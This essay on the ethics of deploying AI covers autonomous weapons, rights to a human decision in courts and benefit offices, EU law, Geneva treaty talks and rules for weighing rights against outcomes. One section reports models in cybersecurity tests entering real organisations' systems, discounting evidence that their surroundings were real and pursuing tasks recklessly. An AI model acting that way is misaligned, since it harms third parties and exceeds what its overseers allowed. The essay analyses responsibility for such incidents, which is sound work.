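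If Petraeus is right, neither a rule requiring a person to approve every strike nor a ban on autonomous weapons would have made a difference. The attack still seems to fail the tracking condition, because the process did not respond to the fact that the building was full of children. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average does not show how much time anyone spent on the school, because many people were working at once and some had probably prepared targets long before. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, which makes meaningful human control hard to ensure.

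Minab is nevertheless a poor example of a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. On the reported facts, the fault was an old database entry, which is ordinary and preventable, rather than a machine learning to do something its makers could not have foreseen. The Asser Institute argues that officers could have set such a system to flag old data, and that failing to do so would breach the duty to take precautions. Calling the strike a mistake would not clear the commanders either, since a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness. Tracing responsibility might also lead past the person who approved the strike to whoever cut the staff assigned to protect civilians. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

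So far, no one has answered for the strike. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* covers a CNN report that the military also delayed a review of the intelligence. By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Governments avoided blame long before AI, and the *Vincennes* had no AI on board. But software makes avoiding blame easier, because the company can point to the officer who made the decision, the officer can point to the recommendation, and outsiders cannot inspect the decision or the recommendation. This supports a narrower limit than Sparrow's. An army that cannot or will not show how it chose its targets should not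 use such systems to choose more.

### When a security test reaches real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Although Anthropic was only running tests, the models should count as deployed for moral purposes from the point at which they could reach outsiders.

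These incidents fit Sparrow's argument better than Minab does, because the models did something that nobody had asked for and their developer had not predicted. Most of the responsibility is still easy to place, because people set up the tests, told the models something false, and could have checked the connection. Whether they were negligent is a familiar kind of question about human conduct, and the answer depends on how easy the error was to notice.

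A smaller part of the responsibility is harder to assign. A company might hire a locksmith to break into a house on a film set but send him to a real one by mistake. If he noticed family photographs and a warm kettle and carried on, we would blame the company for the wrong address and him for ignoring what he saw. Claude was in roughly the locksmith's position, but if it is not a moral agent, nobody can blame it for its share. Anthropic can accept a duty to make amends for that share, since it trained the model and benefits from the tests. Whether it also deserves the blame depends on whether it should have expected the model to ignore such evidence. After these disclosures, developers cannot easily claim that they had no warning.

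Unlike the Pentagon over Minab, Anthropic gave an explanation. But it was explaining its own conduct, and the affected organisations have to rely largely on its honesty.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would deal with part of this problem. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so that outsiders would not have to rely entirely on a company's own account. An organisation that Claude had entered would clearly be a third party. If it could claim compensation without proving that anyone at Anthropic was careless, it would not need to settle how much of the fault lay with the misconfiguration and how much with the model.

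Such a rule would secure compensation and give developers a reason to check their tests, though it would not settle who is to blame. It is easiest to defend when the developer also runs the model. But a small company that has published its model's weights might have to pay for what a copy does years later on a stranger's computer. That comes close to the injustice Matthias described, although making someone pay for an accident is easier to justify than blaming them for it.

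## Do people have a right not to be killed or judged by a machine?

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Its operators had sent it to the gas station, but its onboard AI, which could recognise propane tanks, reportedly chose the final target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone did not reach that target because it failed to get round a nearby building.

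The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who spoke to the *New York Times*. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, says that the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator and sent no radio signals, and that investigators found cheap Nvidia computers inside, with code that showed which kinds of object to attack. Robert Sparrow, interviewed in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), is not convinced that the drone was fully autonomous, pointing out that people had chosen both the gas station and the kind of object to hit. The tanks at one gas station are arguably a specific group of targets, in which case the Pentagon would call the drone semi-autonomous.

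The people who aimed explosives at a gas station in a city wronged the three victims, whether or not software picked the tank. A drone with a human pilot could have missed and killed them too. A pilot watching through a camera might have seen them and turned away, but in 2025 a UN commission found that Russian operators around Kherson had used their cameras to find civilians and attack them.

Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, the city's residents are unwilling subjects of an experiment, which may be an additional wrong that a strike with a proven weapon would not involve. This wrong has little to do with machines choosing targets. Many critics think it is also wrong for a machine to choose the target, but they mainly have in mind weapons that select people, and this drone was searching for a tank.

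### The dignity argument

Many objections to autonomous weapons become weaker as the weapons improve. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that if campaigners condemn the weapons for failing to tell civilians from soldiers, they will have to accept weapons that can. An objection based on human dignity avoids this problem, and it also covers soldiers, whom the enemy may lawfully attack. Koch, in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, sees the same advantage but adds that we cannot observe dignity in people, which makes it hard to show when a weapon violates it.

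The philosopher Peter Asaro gave an influential version of the argument in 2012. He based it on the rights to life and due process, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily, even in war.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a person has judged that it is legitimate.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects someone to kill, no person has made that judgement.
4. So killing people with autonomous weapons violates their rights.

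Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium in 2013. He later argued that a person selected by an algorithm is only a target and cannot appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side. *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes his view that using unmanned systems to apply force in law enforcement is an "affront to human dignity". His case is especially strong in law enforcement because police should normally try to arrest a suspect, and a suspect can talk to an officer.

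Asaro and Heyns make a claim on behalf of the person killed, so their argument is patient-centred. It differs from the argument that killers must act for the right reasons, which concerns a defect in whoever does the killing. Their argument therefore does not depend on whether a machine could ever have a bad motive.

The second step is the difficult one. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) suggests that a right to life in war could be a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely. Accountability is a separate issue, and a robot's bullet hurts no more than a soldier's, so Asaro's argument depends on the word "arbitrarily". A killing is usually considered arbitrary if it has no basis in law or follows no rule, but killings by a weapon that attacks only enemy soldiers, under rules that officers have approved, aren't arbitrary in that sense. Asaro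 therefore needs a stricter sense, in which a killing is arbitrary unless a person has judged that particular use of lethal force.

It is then unclear how much one judgement may cover. An officer who shells a trench judges the bombardment, not each of the 30 men in it. If that is enough, judging the launch of an autonomous weapon also seems to be enough when the officer knows that only enemy troops are in the area. It is much harder to say that she has judged the killings if the weapon will search a whole province for a month.

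### Sparrow's two readings

In "Robots and respect", Sparrow tries to explain why such killing is disrespectful. He starts from a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and direct our hostility at him for something about him that justifies it. Shooting at a soldier because he is fighting you can meet this condition. Sparrow thinks sparing civilians also treats them as people, because it recognises their right not to be attacked.

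If the robot itself does the killing, this relationship is missing, because nobody decides whether the target should live or die. But the robot may be only an officer's tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer and the target. Sparrow accepts that an officer can respect the target without knowing who will die. An officer who fires a missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know either, and many people accept such attacks.

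But he does not think defenders of the weapons can simply call them tools. The more they praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions alone, the less plausible it is that the weapon merely carries out its user's intention. This is a fair complaint about some of the marketing, but it doesn't show that the weapon is a killer in the sense the argument needs, because a machine can be too independent to carry out an officer's intentions reliably without being an agent that owes anyone respect.

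If the weapon is a tool, Sparrow's case depends on convention. Armies forbid soldiers to mutilate dead enemies, even though the dead feel nothing, because mutilation expresses contempt. Societies differ on what counts as mutilation, but the duty not to show contempt varies much less. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill people now expresses contempt in a similar way, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. He concedes that this makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics might prefer, but he still thinks it can support a treaty, since states once disagreed about chemical weapons too.

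The survey is weak support, because people may dislike killer robots for other reasons, such as a fear that they will malfunction. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were doing so. People who thought the weapons treated human beings as vermin would have little reason to change their minds on learning that a rival was developing them. Still, a convention can be worth creating before everyone shares it. Sparrow's argument gives states a reason to agree on a ban, but a much weaker reason to think that an army wrongs its enemies by using the weapons today.

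### What bombs and mines have in common with robots

"Dignity" can mean many things, including rank, self-control, and the equal worth of every person. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it "an integrative and open concept". People on opposite sides of a dispute can both appeal to it, as they do over assisted dying. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, argues that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, so critics need independent evidence of the threat.

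*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, by a philosopher at Loyola University New Orleans, turns this into a test. To justify banning autonomous weapons as such, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* suggests, critics need a feature that all of them have, that nothing else has, and that always offends dignity. The usual candidates fail:

- *The user does not know who will die.* Artillery crews seldom know either, while an army that programs a drone to find one man's face does know.
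- *The victim cannot surrender or plead.* Nobody can surrender to a bomber at 10,000 metres, but a sentry gun can shout a warning and wait.
- *Software treats people as data.* American officials approved drone strikes in Pakistan on men whose names they did not know, because the men's behaviour fitted a pattern. A missile that looks only for tanks needs no data about people.
- *No person decides to attack this particular target.* This is also true of a landmine. It is true of some rocket interceptors as well, and they are not meant to kill anyone.

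Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in this. She advises their opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Our acceptance of bombs does not show that we should accept robots too, although some defenders of the weapons draw this stronger conclusion. The comparison might equally show that some bombing is worse than we thought, and Sparrow notes that it may make people more uneasy about mines.

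The test is also stricter than critics need. They could object to every weapon that selects human targets without a person's decision, whether it uses a neural network or a pressure plate. That objection would cover anti-personnel mines, which most countries have agreed to ban, though mainly because mines keep maiming civilians for decades. It would not cover interceptors, tank-hunting missiles or the Zaporizhzhia drone.

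### A villager and a conscript

Suppose an army is about to clear a town. Soldiers would kill 2 per cent of the civilians, and autonomous weapons would kill 1 per cent. A woman who lives there would probably choose the machines. If the right to a human decision belongs to her, it seems strange to double her risk of death to protect her dignity.

Sparrow considers a similar argument about the tribal areas of Pakistan, where some people reportedly preferred American drone strikes to the far more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. He replies that such consent is coerced, because the attacker is in effect telling people to accept one danger or face a worse one. He is right, and a civilian's preference does not give an army permission to attack. But it can still be good evidence about which of two attacks is worse for her. If the army is entitled to clear her town, it should take her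 preference seriously.

In *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, Koch also asks whether precise weapons that kill instantly might be better for dignity than older ones that left people dying slowly. But a weapon can be precise without being autonomous, so this is mostly a reason to make weapons more precise.

The argument from accuracy is much weaker for enemy soldiers. Suppose a 20-year-old conscript has a 40 per cent chance of being killed if soldiers attack his trench, and a 90 per cent chance if a machine does. He would much rather face the soldiers, who may miss or take pity on him. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once chose not to shoot an enemy soldier because the man was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers, but a machine built to attack enemy soldiers would have shot him.

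The enemy soldier Orwell spared had no right to be spared. The laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot him, and another soldier might have. A consequentialist can count the loss of such chances for mercy as a harm, and can also count the risk that a frightened or hateful soldier will shoot someone he should spare. But losing the chance of mercy does not show that the machine violates a right.

The most defensible part of the dignity argument is that a government owes a justification to anyone it deliberately kills, even if he will never hear it, and is better placed to give one if a human has considered the attack. This is a reason against weapons that select people as targets, and it is stronger when the targets are hard to classify and when there is time for someone to look. It can be outweighed when a machine would greatly reduce the danger to civilians. It is too weak to support the constraint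 that many campaigners want, and it gives little reason to limit weapons aimed at objects.

### Courts and benefit offices

People who face a court or a benefits office can usually argue their case, unlike a soldier under attack. The decision is also supposed to be about them in particular. Both facts make a right to a human decision more plausible in these settings than in war.

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker kept the formula secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, but ruled that such a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges who use the scores must also see warnings, including one that the scores describe groups of offenders, not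 individuals.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible grounds for one: accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, treatment as an individual, and effects on other people. He finds that none supports a general right. Human judges also make mistakes and generalise from earlier cases, and many officials give people little chance to speak. An agency can also offer a hearing when software makes the decision. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

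A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people who receive a score of 30 per cent go on to reoffend. Calibration is a useful check but a very weak guarantee. If 30 per cent of all defendants reoffend, a program that gives everyone a score of 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated, even though it does not distinguish one defendant from another. Huq wants protection for privacy and against discrimination in addition to calibration. But a defendant who receives the same score as everyone else can reasonably ask to be heard as well.

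An Australian scheme shows how automated decisions about benefits can go wrong. From 2015 the government used software to look for people who had received too much, and later stopped having staff check many of the results. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she earned nothing, and the government would demand money back. In 2019 the government conceded that demanding repayment on this basis was unlawful.

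People often cite the scheme, known as Robodebt, as a reason to keep humans in charge, and an official who looked at the woman's payslips would have seen the error. But the averaging would have been just as wrong if a clerk had done it by hand. She had a right to a correct decision and to someone who would listen when she objected. Huq's position explains most of what was wrong with how she was treated.

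It accounts less well for criminal sentences. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, argued in 2019 for "role-reversibility", the principle that judges should be people who could themselves stand trial. On this view, a robot judge would lack something even if its sentences were perfect, because it could never be in the defendant's position. A sceptic may reply that wealthy judges rarely imagine themselves as defendants. But a sentence also expresses a community's blame, and a program that blames nobody can only calculate a number of years. The case for human sentencing seems strong enough to justify some loss of consistency.

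For decisions about benefits, a right to appeal to a person who can change the decision would preserve most of what matters. An office might have 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 are plainly valid. If staff have to decide every claim, people with valid claims may wait weeks for rent money. Letting software approve claims, while only a person can refuse one, would get the 8,000 paid at once and let staff concentrate on the other 2,000. Few people who receive the right payment on time will feel insulted that a machine approved it.

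UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a broader rule. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, a speech he gave in Geneva on the day of the Zaporizhzhia strike, he said that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide". This rule fits healthcare badly. Guterres also praised AI that reads a mother's scan within minutes at a rural clinic. If the clinic has no doctor that week, insisting on a human decision could delay her treatment, and she might reasonably choose the machine.

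### What European law forbids

The European Union has come closest to writing a right to a human decision into law. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, and can give their own view and contest the result.

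The word "solely" could have made Article 22 easy to evade, since a company might have an employee click "approve" on everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

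Article 22 has the form of a right, and its exception for consent fits that form because people can normally waive their own rights. But the article also lets a parliament authorise automated decisions to save money and time, provided that it adds safeguards. In practice, the article therefore protects a pro tanto claim, which other considerations can outweigh.

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some practices altogether. These bans have applied since February 2025. Some hold however well the system works, while others depend on how much harm it does or prevents:

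| Banned practice | Does the ban depend on outcomes? |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | No. A more accurate system would still be illegal |
| Using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics or sexual orientation | Hardly. There is an exception for some labelling and filtering of data |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour | Partly. The resulting treatment must be disproportionate, or unrelated to where the data came from |
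| Reading emotions at work or school | Partly. Medical and safety uses are allowed |
| Manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | Yes. Significant harm must result or be reasonably likely |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Yes. Police may use it for certain grave purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child |

The ban on predicting crime is the clearest example of a deontological limit. According to the Act's preamble, people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", in line with the presumption of innocence. Suppose a program could identify from personality tests, with 95 per cent accuracy, who would commit a robbery. A consequentialist would have to consider using it, but the Act forbids its use. The ban guarantees that nobody is treated as a future criminal merely because of the kind of person they seem to be. It does not guarantee that a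 person makes every such judgement, because police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime.

The rule on facial recognition, by contrast, requires police to weigh outcomes. Before using it, they have to weigh how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be without it against the consequences for the rights of everyone the cameras will scan. They also normally need permission from a court or an independent authority. Lawmakers banned reading emotions because they worried both about employers' power over workers and about whether the technology works. If it became reliable, only the first worry would remain.

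The Act mostly regulates AI in courts and benefit offices rather than banning it. Systems that help judges interpret the law, or help officials decide who receives public assistance, count as high-risk, and their users will have to assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. The preamble says that AI should not replace judges, but no article explicitly prohibits automated sentencing. The Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes, so it does not cover drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

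### From a red line to an "instrument"

In the same speech on 6 July, Guterres called machines that take a life without human control "morally repugnant" and said international law must ban them. He urged governments not to "wait for atrocity to act". On 25 August, the day after the *New York Times* published its account of the strike, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross committee, issued a joint appeal. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", as The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported.

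Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes a push for a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of weapon. The treaty would ban weapons that deliberately target people, however accurate they were, which would write the dignity argument into law. It would also ban weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict. This second ban is easier to defend on consequentialist grounds, and engineers could avoid it by making a weapon more predictable. The ban on targeting people would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, because it was searching for propane tanks. The ban on unpredictable weapons might have, depending on how well the drone's operators knew what it would do near a building.

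Governments took up the question on 16 November, when the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort to begin work on a binding protocol. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported one or were open to it. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

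*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker on the final night. The proposed "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the draft still told states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

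Jurist reported that a group of government experts will work on this text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross committee regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. If those rules are sufficient, a soldier has no separate complaint about being targeted by a machine, so the diplomats were partly disputing the dignity argument.

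The talks matter to Sparrow's version of the argument because that version depends on shared conventions. Support from 98 states suggests that such a convention may be forming, but some of the armies most likely to use the weapons have not accepted it. A convention could still form without them. The United States ratified the 1925 ban on gas warfare only in 1975, long after most people had come to regard gas as an illegitimate weapon.

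Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this, and concluded a treaty in 1997 without the United States or Russia. The United States used almost no such mines for the next two decades, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

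## Can both kinds of reason be joined in one rule for deployment?

The Geneva campaigners wanted to ban weapons that target people, however accurate those weapons were. A consequentialist would oppose such a ban if one of the weapons spared many civilians and did not make war more likely. Conversely, a consequentialist may want to forbid an underwater drone that trails nuclear-armed submarines, even though it hurts nobody and so seems to violate no one's rights. Those submarines deter a nuclear attack only as long as the enemy cannot find them.

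An official who takes both kinds of reason seriously needs a way to decide cases where they conflict. She could give duties and rights strict priority, or override them when enough lives are at stake. If she is unsure which moral theory is right, she could also weigh each theory by how likely she thinks it is to be right.

### Duties and rights first

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose what they call a confluence model, which gives deontological arguments strict priority over consequences, so officials never weigh the two against each other in the same case. If a deontological argument against using a weapon applies, no good outcome can override it. If none applies, officials decide by consequences, and they have to count wide effects such as arms races as well as narrow ones on the battlefield.

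To apply the model, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level 1, a person selects the targets and starts every attack. At level 2, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects a target, but a person must approve it. At level 4, a person has a limited time to veto the program's choice. At level 5, nobody is involved. They add that a veto counts only if the operator has enough time to use it.

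The model gives different verdicts on four weapons:

| Weapon | Do duties or rights apply? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Super aEgis II sentry gun | Yes, it shoots people | A person should approve each target (level 3) |
| Brimstone missile, searching alone | Yes, it can kill vehicle crews and bystanders | An operator sets the limits beforehand and can veto the strike (level 4) |
| Iron Dome | No, it shoots down rockets | It may act alone in areas that officers have chosen (level 5) |
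| Swarm aimed at uninhabited infrastructure | No, if nobody is harmed | Forbidden if it threatens peace, allowed otherwise |

The first rule forbids the sentry gun from firing on its own. It would allow the gun to fire if a human had a workable chance to veto the shot, but Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer to require human approval because guards on a quiet border have time to think. Brimstone's operator must decide beforehand what kinds of target the missile may attack, where and for how long, and must be able to call it off if civilians appear. That last condition could undermine the purpose of a fire-and-forget missile, which is to free its crew from staying in contact with it.

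Iron Dome's operators have too little time to exercise a meaningful veto, but the model does not require one. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter about similar systems that protect vehicles, because a vehicle may drive into a crowded street. They say the crew should switch off the fully autonomous mode there.

Human approval would not make the swarm acceptable if it threatened peace. A swarm that could disable a country's early-warning radars might frighten its government into launching missiles early, even if an officer had approved every radar on the list. The submarine-trailing drone, which has to be autonomous because radio signals travel badly through salt water, is unacceptable for the same reason. A swarm that could only cut a remote railway line would probably be acceptable.

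It can be hard to tell whether any rights are at stake. A power station may be uninhabited, but attacking it may kill patients if it supplies a hospital. Under the confluence model, the attack must then be treated as a possible violation of the patients' rights, so the first rule applies to the swarm instead of the second.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also admit that one of their deontological arguments, that today's weapons fail to obey the laws of war, supports only a moratorium, because future weapons might be able to obey them. Their case for a permanent ban on lethal autonomous weapons therefore rests on answerability and dignity. Both seem to be pro tanto reasons, but the confluence model treats them as if nothing could outweigh them.

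### What strict priority leaves out

Suppose raiders rush a border village at night, too fast for an operator to review each target. A sentry gun that waits for approval would save 100 villagers, and one that fires without approval would save 300. Under the confluence model, the army must not let the gun fire without approval, even if doing so would save 20,000 more lives instead of 200 more.

Amoroso and Tamburrini defend this strictness by appealing to law. Some international norms, known as *jus cogens*, are so basic that states may not set them aside even by treaty, such as the ban on genocide. They think the basic principles of the laws of war and of human rights law have the same rank, so nobody may trade them for a greater good. On this view, officials should follow the priority rule whatever moral theory they hold.

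The legal argument is weaker than it looks. A rule against attacking civilians may well have this rank, but governments were still arguing in November about whether any rule should stop a machine from selecting a soldier as a target. The laws of war also depend on outcomes, since they permit an attack that will kill civilians if the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage.

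A deontologist can object too, because the villagers have a claim on their own army to protect them. If that claim is a right, there are rights on both sides, and a rule that puts rights before consequences does not help the army choose.

### Priority up to a limit

Threshold deontologists keep the constraint until the consequences of obeying it become dire enough, at which point "consequentialism takes over", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*. Suppose the army adopts a rule that no machine may select a person to kill without human approval, unless letting it do so would save at least 1,000 more lives. The gun at the village must wait for approval, because firing without it would save only 200 more people. The army may let the gun fire without approval in a town where doing so would save 1,500 more.

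A defender of this threshold has to explain why it is 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that such thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary" and are added only to save the theory from counterexamples.

Alexander also pointed out a problem with cases just below the line. Suppose 999 people in a town will die unless the gun fires alone. The army has to let them die. But if an officer brings one more person into the town, 1,000 lives are at stake, so the gun may fire, and all 1,000 survive, including the newcomer. It is very hard to believe that putting another person in danger could make the killing permissible.

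A defender can reply that public rules often need an exact threshold even where the moral difference is gradual. People's judgement doesn't suddenly improve when they turn eighteen, but a fixed voting age is still better than testing every teenager's judgement. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the exact number, but the defender still has to explain why the threshold should be near 1,000 rather than 10 or a million. In practice, the forecast may be a bigger problem than the threshold. If planners' estimates of the lives saved range from 300 to 4,000, who makes the estimate matters more than whether the threshold is 900 or 1,000.

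Another version uses a sliding scale, on which a worse wrong needs a larger benefit to justify it. The army might require 20 saved lives for each person the gun selects by itself. A gun that would select 60 raiders would then have to save 1,200 people. This avoids treating one killing and 60 killings alike, and it removes the sudden jump at 1,000. But a consequentialist who counted each such killing as 20 deaths would reach the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a threat that threshold deontology will collapse into a kind of consequentialism. Threshold deontologists can accept the arithmetic and still insist that the figure is 20 because of what the army owes the people it kills.

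### Dividing a risk

So far the army has known that the gun would break the constraint. Usually there is only a chance of this, for instance that a weapon will kill a civilian who is nowhere near a military target. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this is a serious problem for any theory that gives some reasons absolute priority over others. If the smallest chance of breaking a constraint is enough to forbid an act, the problem of paralysis returns, and even Iron Dome is forbidden because its debris could fall on someone. If an act is forbidden only when it is certain to break the constraint, the constraint almost never applies. The remaining option is to forbid an act when the probability that it breaks the constraint is above some limit.

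Suppose an army may launch a weapon only if the chance of wrongly killing a civilian is below 1 per cent, and each launch has a chance of 0.9 per cent. Every launch is then acceptable. But over 100 independent launches, the chance of at least one wrongful killing is

1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60 per cent. An army that seeks approval for the whole campaign will fail the test, while one that seeks approval for each launch will pass it 100 times. A company could divide the release of an AI agent in the same way, by country or by month.

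The natural fix is to apply the limit to the whole series of actions. Huemer replies that this would rule out criminal courts, because millions of trials are almost certain to convict someone innocent even if every jury is extremely careful. It is also unclear whose actions belong to the series. If other people's actions count, one unit may have to hold its fire because another unit fired yesterday.

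Another repair limits the risk to each person, however many people are exposed. Huemer tests it with a soldier in a just war who has two ways to end the fighting, both of which would save far more lives than they take. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10 per cent on each person's risk of wrongful death would forbid shooting the brother but allow destroying a city, because each resident's risk is exactly 10 per cent. This is absurd, so a limit on individual risk cannot be the only rule.

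Huemer prefers to give every constraint a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of breaking the constraint. If justifying one certain wrongful killing requires saving 1,000 lives, a launch with a 0.9 per cent chance of one requires saving 9. A hundred such launches require saving 900, whether the army assesses them separately or together, so it gains nothing by dividing them. This seems the best way to handle risk within a threshold view. A strict deontologist will object that it permits any act if the stakes are high enough, and somebody still has to defend the figure of 1,000.

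### Unsure which theory is right

Many officials are not committed to either theory. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what people should do when they have only some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. One answer is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, but the result can then depend on how the theories are divided. Suppose Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. Under this rule, she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. The theory that forbids killing is now the most likely single theory, so she should not kill, although both versions of utilitarianism still require it.

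Following the likelier theory also ignores how much is at stake. It seems reckless to do something that is only slightly more likely than not to be fine if the other theory makes it a terrible wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, they multiply how strongly each theory favours it (its choiceworthiness) by the credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

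Imagine a defence minister who has to decide whether to deploy an autonomous weapon that would save 40 lives overall. She has 60 per cent credence in consequentialism and 40 per cent in a deontological theory on which deployment also wrongs the people the weapon selects. Let *C* be the number of saved lives it would take to outweigh that wrong. Compared with not deploying, the weapon is worth 40 on the first theory and 40 − *C* on the second, so its expected value is

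0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (40 − *C*) = 40 − 0.4*C*

| Lives needed to outweigh the wrong (*C*) | Expected value of deploying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +20 | Deploy |
| 100 | 0 | Either |
| 200 | −40 | Do not deploy |

The minister's forecasts and credences are the same in every row. The verdict reverses only because her comparison between the two theories changes. In effect, she applies 40 per cent of the deontologist's threshold, so with the army's threshold of 1,000, she could deploy the weapon only if it would save more than 400 lives.

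Sceptics argue that such comparisons between theories are meaningless. Doubling every number in a theory changes none of that theory's own verdicts, so they think no scale is the correct one. Yet doubling the numbers for only one of the minister's theories could change what she should do. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that some comparisons are obvious. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals matter can still agree about the value of saving a human life. Both of the minister's theories also place the same value on saving lives, so she can use lives as the unit. The theories do not determine *C*, though, and she can estimate it only if her deontology can be overridden at some point.

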